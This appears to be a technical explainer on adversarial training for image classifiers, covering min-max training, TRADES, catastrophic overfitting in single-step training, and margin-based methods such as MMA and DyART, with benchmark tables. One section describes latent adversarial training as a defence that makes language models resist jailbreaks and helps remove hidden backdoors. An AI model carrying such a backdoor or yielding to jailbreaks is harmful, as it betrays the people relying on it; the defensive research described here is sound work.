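Adversarial training uses an attack to enlarge a network's margins rather than measure them. At each training step, a fixed-budget attack perturbs a batch of images, and the network learns to assign the perturbed images their original labels. In the standard method, every image has the same budget ε, whatever its margin.

### The min-max objective

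Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD searches for the inner maximum. If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 throughout the ε-ball around an image, the true class always has a probability above one half there, so the image's margin exceeds ε.

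In pseudocode, one training step is:

```
take a batch of images x with labels y
δ ← perturbation that K steps of PGD find against the current weights
g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to θ, keeping δ fixed
θ ← θ − η · g
```

Here η is the learning rate. The attack runs again for every batch because a perturbation that causes a misclassification with the current weights may not cause one after the next update.

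Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10: ten attack steps of ε/4 with ε = 8/255, batches of 128 images, and 100 passes through the training images. Each attack step and the weight update need a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training step takes 11 pairs of passes instead of the one pair in ordinary training. A ResNet-18 trained this way correctly classified 85.0% of the unperturbed test images, and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

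### Why the worst perturbation gives the right gradient

The pseudocode keeps δ fixed while it computes the gradient for the weights. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it moves when they change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows when training can ignore this movement. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss within the budget. If the loss and its gradient with respect to θ are continuous, and a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, then

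∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ and δ* stays fixed on the right. The movement of δ* has no first-order effect because δ* is already at the maximum, where a tiny allowed change cannot raise the loss at first order.

An example with one weight θ and a scalar perturbation δ shows this. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ both between −2 and 2. For a given θ, the loss is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2, and the derivative of this maximum is θ. With δ fixed, the derivative of the original loss with respect to θ is δ, which also equals θ at the worst perturbation, consistent with the theorem.

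PGD may find a good perturbation but not the worst one. With θ = 1, the worst perturbation is 1, the highest loss is 0.5 and the correct gradient is 1. If PGD stops at 0.8, the loss is 0.48, which is only 4% too low, but the gradient is 0.8, which is 20% too small. In a real network, the gradient at a different local maximum can also point in a different direction.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose two tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction (0, −1) would lower both, but training computes the gradient for only one perturbation per image. Near-ties may be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar losses around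 the same image.

An imperfect attack also changes what training minimises. PGD never finds a loss higher than the true maximum, so the average training loss is a lower bound on the min-max objective. The training loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become less effective. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising an upper bound.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

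At a perturbation size of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an ordinary network has 0%. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.7%, using the lowest value anyone had found for each network. The leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
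|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

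The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic design. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

Extra images account for much of the gain. The two 2020 networks come from the same paper and have the same design, but the one trained on additional photographs is 8.7 points more robust. The 2023 network was trained on half as many synthetic images as the 2021 network but did 4.6 points better. Its images came from a better generator, although other differences in training may also have contributed.

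Larger networks helped too. The 2021 paper used the same 100 million synthetic images to train three sizes of network. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for the WideResNet-70-16.

Robust accuracy can improve without extra images or a larger network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) cites benchmark results in which using a running average of the weights raised the robust accuracy of PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5%.

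The best results require a lot of data and computation. According to Habibi and colleagues, training with the leading method used 500 million samples, 300 million of them unique, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They cite a scaling analysis whose conclusion was that more computation alone is unlikely to bring current methods up to human robustness. On CIFAR-100, the highest figure on RobustBench is much lower, at 42.7%, for a network trained on 50 million synthetic images.

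Adversarially trained networks also make more errors on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet than ordinary networks of exactly the same design, where published accuracies were available. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.7%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network of any design. The same-design comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, because many of the robust networks were trained on extra images that the ordinary ones did not have.

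Even the most robust networks differ greatly from human vision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas photographs of one class had about 10 by the same measure. A set with so many dimensions fills much of the image space, so almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that had fewer dimensions and lay farther from images. But even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the photographs.

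### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

The 2019 network in the table was trained with TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It was 9 points more robust than the network by Mądry and colleagues, with the same design and no extra images. The evaluation used a slightly smaller budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255, which should make little difference.

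TRADES starts from an exact division of the errors under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right with a margin of at most ε. The RobustBench figures give both, although a stronger attack could raise the measured boundary error.

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
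|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Highest entry, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

TRADES reduced the boundary error by 11 points and increased the natural error by 2. Neither error can guide training directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. TRADES therefore minimises a smooth substitute for each:

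L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. In the second, p(x) is the network's class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the probabilities for the perturbed image differ from p(x). The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Too large a β reduces accuracy, because a network can make the second term zero by giving every image the same probabilities, which would make it useless as a classifier.

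The attack in TRADES maximises the second term, so it searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, whether or not the output gets worse. For example, suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.3, so its prediction is already wrong. One perturbation within the budget lowers this probability to 0.1, and another raises it to 0.6.

| Probability of the true class after the perturbation | Cross-entropy | KL from the original prediction |
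|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

An attack on the cross-entropy would produce the first perturbation. TRADES would produce the second because that perturbation changes the prediction more, even though it corrects the error. The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, so researchers can also compute it for unlabelled images.

The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, at the original image, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack that started there would never move, so TRADES starts from a nearby random point.

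Some of the advantage over the 2017 network may come from other details of training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used PGD training but stopped it early, before robust accuracy on new images could decline. Its network listed on RobustBench is as deep as the TRADES network and twice as wide, and it reached 53.4%, slightly more than TRADES.

### How single-step training collapses

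Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces a training step from 11 pairs of passes to two. Training with FGSM often works for a while and then fails suddenly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

It happens because FGSM tests only one point for each image. Suppose the logit margin changes as follows along the direction of the FGSM step, with distances in brightness levels:

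| Distance | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Collapsed network | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

An FGSM step of 8 levels gives a lower loss on the collapsed network than on the robust one, so training favours the collapsed network. FGSM misses the errors at perturbations of 2 and 4 levels, which PGD can find with shorter steps. The training loss has fallen because the attack has become less effective.

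Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, saw a similar pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255. After the collapse, its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists perturbations of certain sizes but not smaller ones.

Pan followed the collapse in detail by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. In one run, robust accuracy on held-out images under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training images. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their running average. Between two consecutive saves, the network changed as follows:

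| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten steps of PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. FGSM's steps therefore no longer pointed towards the perturbations that caused errors. A weak version of PGD, with three steps of 2/255, was also misleading because robust accuracy against it rose to 86%, while robust accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed.

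The running average of the weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan therefore tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights and the current ones, running the training attack again at each point. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5% along these lines. After the collapse, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% from the averaged weights to the current ones. Because the training loss is nearly flat along the line, it does little to move the weights back toward the average.

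During the collapse, about 16% of the previously robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with the smallest logit margins tended to become vulnerable first. The order in a second training run was similar but far from identical (rank correlation 0.48).

### Resetting the weights

Pan's method replaces the weights with their running average when robustness starts to collapse. After each pass through the training images, it measures accuracy on 1,000 held-out images under ten steps of PGD. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it resets the weights to this average. It allows at most five resets, with at least three passes between them.

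The reset threshold affects the final robust accuracy. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. Pan ran the same training with thresholds of 8 and 10 points. With the 8-point threshold, the network finished with 50.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With the 10-point threshold, the reset came one pass later, when the average had also started to deteriorate, and the network finished with 7.9%.

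The resets work only if the running average stays robust, so Pan added two penalties to the training loss to keep the logits for an image and its perturbed version close. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. With resets, robust accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack.

The table compares this result with the benchmark's published results for other methods. The CIFAR networks are all ResNet-18s, with a budget of 8/255.

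| Training method | Main addition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM-RS | random starting point | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | stronger noise, no clipping to ε | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | penalty for gradients that change direction within the budget | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| LIET | removal of label information from the starting point | 49.99% | 26.64% |
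| NuAT | penalty on logit changes across a whole batch | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| Pan's method | two logit penalties and resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | several attack steps | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | several attack steps | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM scores 37% in this table only because the benchmark evaluates the checkpoint that did best against PGD, usually one saved before the collapse. FGSM-RS results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across CIFAR-10 runs, so a random start gave unreliable protection. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about two hours for PGD training.

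Pan's improvement over NuAT on CIFAR-10 is only 0.35 points, and the evidence for the resets is limited. Only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs triggered any, and none of the CIFAR-100 runs did, so the CIFAR-100 result reflects the penalties alone. Pan also points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, since at that rate all four would still survive about one time in 20. Resets could not rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifted too. In another run, the network lost its robustness on test images without triggering a warning, because its accuracy on held-out images stayed high.

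### Varying the attack during training

SORA changes the length of the attack step to prevent the collapse. Training already computes one gradient to make the FGSM perturbation and another, after the perturbation, to update the weights. If the loss is nearly linear, these two gradients are nearly the same. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine between them, which they call PertAlign and which takes almost no extra computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

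To set the step length, SORA uses a related ratio:

r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

Here g is the gradient before the step, p contains its signs, and g′ is the gradient after the step. If the gradient has not changed, r is 1. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

0.02 / (1 − v), but no more than 2ε.

With ε = 8/255, the maximum step is 16 brightness levels when v is above about 0.68, about 10 when v is 0.5, and about 5 when v is 0. SORA then chooses a random step between zero and this maximum for each colour value, so the network cannot overfit to one perturbation size. It clips the result only to the valid pixel range, so some training perturbations are larger than ε.

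Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset. The table gives results for PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The AAER method penalises perturbed images whose loss is lower than that of the originals.

| Method | PathMNIST, no attack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
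| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, where the other three methods had almost no robustness. These methods used their best published settings, and the team reports that further tuning either failed on PathMNIST or made results worse on other datasets. Removing the step-length rule reduced SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2% under ten steps of PGD. The rule had little effect on CIFAR-10 because the maximum step stayed at its limit for nearly all of training.

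In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to images on which the network has little confidence in the true class. They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. The network tolerated the larger budget for the high-confidence group, but using it for low-confidence images made a collapse more likely. This fits Pan's finding that images with small logit margins lose their robustness first.

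In a finer test with 32 groups, Zhao and colleagues reduced the budget to 4/255 for the least confident group. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points without an attack and by 0.5 points under PGD. Their full method assigns budgets between 4/255 and 12/255 according to confidence, adjusts the labels, and adds a penalty that smooths the network's output. It reached 59.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, against 55.4% for the best earlier fast method in their comparison.

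These PGD results are not comparable with AutoAttack results. In the same comparison, a multi-step method called LAS-AWP had 55.2% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 49.5% under AutoAttack. Improvements can also be smaller under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales a network's internal signals, which raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD but from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.

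### Language models: perturbing the activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount, so a perturbation budget for pixels has no direct equivalent in text. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which its layers compute further lists, called activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these numbers instead of the text.

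Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for a prompt x, and let F be the rest of the model. The objective is then

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( F(h(x) + δ), y ) ],

where y is the response that the model should give, such as a refusal to help with a harmful request. The inner search changes only δ. The outer minimisation changes the model's weights so that it still gives the right response when its activations are perturbed. Developers usually add a second loss on harmless requests, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The perturbations exist only during training.

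This defence can take much less computation than searching for harmful prompts during training, because gradient steps work directly on activations but not on tokens. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested it in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Their version made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. It outperformed R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on adversarial text, with orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, even when the trigger was unknown.

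The budget ε is harder to interpret for activations than for images. Typical activation sizes vary between layers, so the same ε can be a large change in one layer and a tiny one in another. The ball around h(x) also contains activations that no text would produce, while a small rewording of a prompt may move the activations outside it. A model that resists every perturbation within ε is therefore not guaranteed to resist any particular set of prompts, so researchers have to test it with actual text.

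## Max-margin adversarial training: a perturbation size for each example

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues, perturbs each image by its current margin, which is measured again every time the image comes up in training. A fixed training budget of 8/255 would move an image whose margin is 1/255 far past the decision boundary, but wouldn't move an image whose margin is 20/255 far enough to reach it.

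### The objective

Let d(x) be the margin of an image x under the current weights θ. MMA training minimises

[sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x))] + β · [sum over misclassified images of J(x)],

where J is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy and β balances the two sums. The first sum falls as margins grow, but an image stops counting once its margin reaches d_max. If d_max is 32 brightness levels, images with margins of 2, 10 and 40 levels contribute 30, 22 and 0. One more level of margin is worth the same for the first image as for the second, so the objective favours a high average margin. A support vector machine, the classical max-margin classifier, maximises the smallest margin instead.

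A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and a small change to the weights usually leaves the margin at zero. The margin therefore gives no direction for improving the weights, so training uses an ordinary loss for these images.

### The gradient of a margin

In training with a fixed budget, the attack searches the same ball whatever the weights are, so Danskin's theorem applies. MMA training needs the gradient of a different quantity:

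d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to L(δ, θ) ≥ 0,

where L is the negative logit margin at x + δ. The weights do not appear in ‖δ‖ at all. They affect the margin only through the constraint, which determines which perturbations cause an error. Holding δ fixed and differentiating ‖δ‖ with respect to the weights would give zero.

Ding and colleagues solve this for smooth losses and norms. If δ* is the smallest successful perturbation, then

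∇θ d(x) = −C · ∇θ L(δ*, θ), with C = (∇δ‖δ*‖ · ∇δL) / ‖∇δL‖₂².

Here ∇θL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the fixed point x + δ*, and ∇δL is its gradient with respect to the perturbation. The vector ∇δ‖δ*‖ is the direction in which the perturbation's norm grows fastest. C is positive because, at the nearest error, the loss also rises with distance from x. The published formula omits the minus sign, but the derivation requires it. In l2, C is 1 / ‖∇δL‖₂, so the margin grows by the drop in the loss at δ* divided by the slope of the loss there.

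We can check the formula on the earlier two-dimensional example by changing its score to θ − x₁ − x₂², where θ is a single weight, currently 1. The margin at the origin is √(θ − 0.25), or 0.866, and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.577. At the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.71), raising θ lowers the loss at a rate of 1, and the slope of the loss is √3, so the formula gives 1/√3, which is also 0.577. An attack that stopped at (1, 0), where the slope is 1, would overestimate the derivative by more than 70%.

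The formula requires a unique nearest error that moves smoothly as the weights change. ReLU networks and the l-infinity norm both have kinks, so for them Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some direction in weight space both lowers the loss at δ* and enlarges the margin. They consider the ball around x whose radius is the current margin. The highest loss in that ball is zero, so if a change to the weights makes this maximum negative, the ball no longer contains any errors and the margin has grown. Both results concern a single image, a suitably small step and the exact δ*, which no attack is guaranteed to find.

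### Lowering the loss at the wrong distance

Ding and colleagues illustrate why the distance matters with an input that is a single number, whose loss rises steadily as the perturbation grows. The table adds numbers to their example and includes another update, C, for a budget smaller than the margin. It gives the loss L at five distances, measured in brightness levels.

| Weights | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Margin |
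|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After update A | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| After update B | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| After update C | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

With a training budget of 8, training minimizes only the loss at 8. Updates A and B both lower that loss from 2 to 1, but A raises the margin to 6 while B cuts it to 2. With a budget of 2, update C counts as an improvement because it lowers the loss at 2, even though it reduces the margin to 3.5. Only A lowers the loss at 4, the original distance to the boundary, and only A increases the margin.

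Fixed-budget training with this loss does maximise a distance, but it may not be the margin. Let ρ be the highest loss within ε before an update. If the update lowers the highest loss within ε, the nearest point at which the loss reaches ρ cannot move closer to the image. How the distance to that point relates to the margin depends on ε:

- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative. The loss reaches ρ before it reaches zero, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin. Update C raises this bound from 2 to 2.5.
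- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the distance is the margin itself.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive and the distance is an upper bound on the margin. Update B raises this bound beyond 8 while the margin halves.

A higher lower bound on the margin is somewhat useful because it means no error has appeared within ε, but a higher upper bound guarantees nothing about the margin. Ding and colleagues therefore predicted that training with a large ε would work better if ε started small and grew, because most margins are close to zero at the start of training.

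### The training procedure

In practice, MMA training replaces the margin in the objective with the cross-entropy loss at x + δ*:

```
for each batch:
    for each correctly classified image x:
        δ ← smallest successful perturbation found,
            starting the search from length ε[x]
        ε[x] ← size of δ
    θ ← gradient step on
          loss on misclassified images
        + 1/3 · loss on correctly classified images
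        + 2/3 · loss at x + δ for images with ε[x] < d_max
```

The search uses adaptive-norm PGD to look for the smooth version of the boundary, where the true class has a probability of one half. There, the gradient of the cross-entropy is half that of the smooth logit margin, so switching to cross-entropy doesn't change the relative weight of the images. Leaving out C gives more weight to images near which the loss is steep, because their C is small, so they influence training more than they would under the true gradient of the average margin.

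Ding and colleagues added the loss on correctly classified original images because training without it made the loss very flat around each image, which made PGD less effective. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without the extra term, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.7% under PGD alone and 46.3% when they combined PGD with transfer attacks, which reuse perturbations made on other networks. The extra term reduced this difference from 7.4 points to 3.0.

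At larger budgets, the gap remained wide even with the extra term. At 16/255, the same MMA network had 30.0% robust accuracy under PGD and 18.9% under the combined attacks, while a PGD-trained network had almost the same accuracy under both. Such a gap can indicate gradient masking. Ding and colleagues thought masking unlikely because a gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no errors that PGD had missed, but on CIFAR-10 they ran that attack only at 8/255.

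### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε and d_max. The table gives robust accuracy under the combined attacks. The average includes accuracy without an attack and accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. "Rising" means that ε grew from zero during the first 50 passes through the training images.

| Training (in units of 1/255) | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average |
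|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| PGD, ε = 12 | 77.9% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| PGD, ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PGD, ε rising to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
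| MMA, d_max = 20 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 29.8% | 16.6% | 28.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 29.4% |

PGD training with ε = 24/255 did no better than random guessing among ten classes, but it succeeded when ε was increased gradually, as the theory predicts. MMA training was much less sensitive to the choice of d_max. With d_max = 32/255, a distance at which no network in the comparison was robust, it still reached 84.4% accuracy on unperturbed images. The most similar PGD network, trained with ε = 12/255, had similar robust accuracy for perturbation sizes from 8/255 to 16/255 but was 6.5 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

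At 8/255, the usual budget, MMA training had no clear advantage. A second MMA network with d_max = 32/255, which differed from the first only in its random seed, had 46.0% robust accuracy, slightly less than PGD training with ε = 8/255. A TRADES network did better than MMA at budgets up to 12/255, with 52.9% at 8/255, but it was larger.

On MNIST, letting ε rise was enough, and margins for individual images brought no further gain:

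| Training | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| PGD, ε = 0.45 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| PGD, ε rising to 0.45 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
| MMA, d_max = 0.45 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 85.2% |

Ding and colleagues also measured l2 distances on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They counted the distance as zero for images that the network already misclassified.

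| Training | Accuracy, no attack | 25th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| PGD, ε = 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| PGD, ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 0 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| MMA, d_max = 2.0 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| MMA, d_max = 3.0 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

Although MMA training is designed to increase the average margin, PGD training with ε = 2.5 gave the highest mean distance. It did so by enlarging margins that were already large, and the resulting network misclassified more than a third of the images. PGD training with a well-chosen ε of 1.0 gave nearly the same distances and accuracy as MMA training with d_max = 2.0, so the main practical benefit of MMA training is that it needs less tuning.

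Ding and colleagues tracked the l2 margins of 500 training images during training. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA training at d_max = 3.0. They concluded that PGD training stops making progress on difficult images. Much of this difference may come from misclassified images, whose margins are zero. The PGD-trained network misclassified 35% of test images, and the MMA-trained network misclassified 18%.

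### A later test with AutoAttack

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) retrained MMA on a WideResNet-28-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. At 8/255, MMA had 44.0% robust accuracy, compared with 53.2% for PGD training with a fixed ε of 8/255. MMA also had lower robust accuracy at the four other budgets they tried, from 2/255 to 16/255, and lower accuracy without an attack. In a second set of experiments with a different normalisation layer, the gap at 8/255 was similar, with 38.6% for MMA and 46.3% for PGD training.

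Xu and colleagues trained a larger network, with weight averaging and early stopping, rather than retesting the original networks, and they were proposing a rival method. Still, the advantage MMA had at large budgets in the original experiments did not appear in this new setting with a different attack.

### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues' own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), is motivated by a limitation of the MMA theory. The theory shows how to enlarge one image's margin, but a training step changes the boundary around every image at once.

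They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin R changes during training:

s = ∇θφ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇xφ(x̂)‖q

Here φ is the logit margin, x̂ is the nearest boundary point, θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights, and the q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the margin. The numerator is the rate at which the logit margin rises at x̂. Dividing it by the q-norm of the gradient converts it into a rate of change in distance, as in the margin formula for a linear classifier. If a step raises the logit margin at x̂ by 0.5 and the gradient there has an l1 norm of 100, the l-infinity margin grows by about 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels. Unlike Ding and colleagues' formula, this one also covers l-infinity. It also holds at a boundary point that is only locally nearest, but then it gives the speed of only that part of the boundary.

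A negative speed means the boundary is moving towards the image. Xu and colleagues measured speeds during one step of PGD training on CIFAR-10, using two partly trained ResNet-18s, one trained normally until then and the other adversarially. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed on the first network and 29.4% on the second. So the step made nearly three in ten of these vulnerable images more vulnerable, even though it was computed from those same images.

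### Favouring small margins

DyART gives each margin R a cost and minimises the average cost together with the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The cost is

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

During a step, the total loss changes at a rate equal to the sum of h′(R) · s over the images. A step can lower this total even if some margins shrink, as long as others grow enough. Because h is steepest at small margins, shrinking a small margin raises the loss more than shrinking a large one by the same amount. In MMA training, the hinge has the same slope for every margin below d_max, so shrinking any of these margins by the same amount raises the loss equally.

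DyART uses a smooth approximation of the decision boundary, so its adapted version of FAB needs one gradient per step instead of one per class. MMA training uses a similar approximation, but DyART's is closer to the real boundary. With ten classes, the logit margin on the smooth boundary is at most 0.44 in DyART and 2.2 in MMA training. The adapted FAB runs for 20 steps, and training discards boundary points that fail two checks. The points it keeps are still only approximate, since most would fail a stricter test for the nearest l-infinity point. DyART begins with ten passes of ordinary training because it can measure margins only for correctly classified images.

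DyART reduced the conflict between images. On the network that had so far had only ordinary training, 29.2% of images with margins below 4/255 had negative speeds under a PGD step, compared with 15.3% under a DyART step. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 after full training without extra images.

| Method | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
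|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.7% | 79.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |

DyART was much more robust than MMA, but it led TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255, and TRADES did better at the two largest perturbation sizes. Without an attack, DyART was 2.6 points more accurate than TRADES. With additional synthetic images, DyART reached 63.9% accuracy at 8/255.

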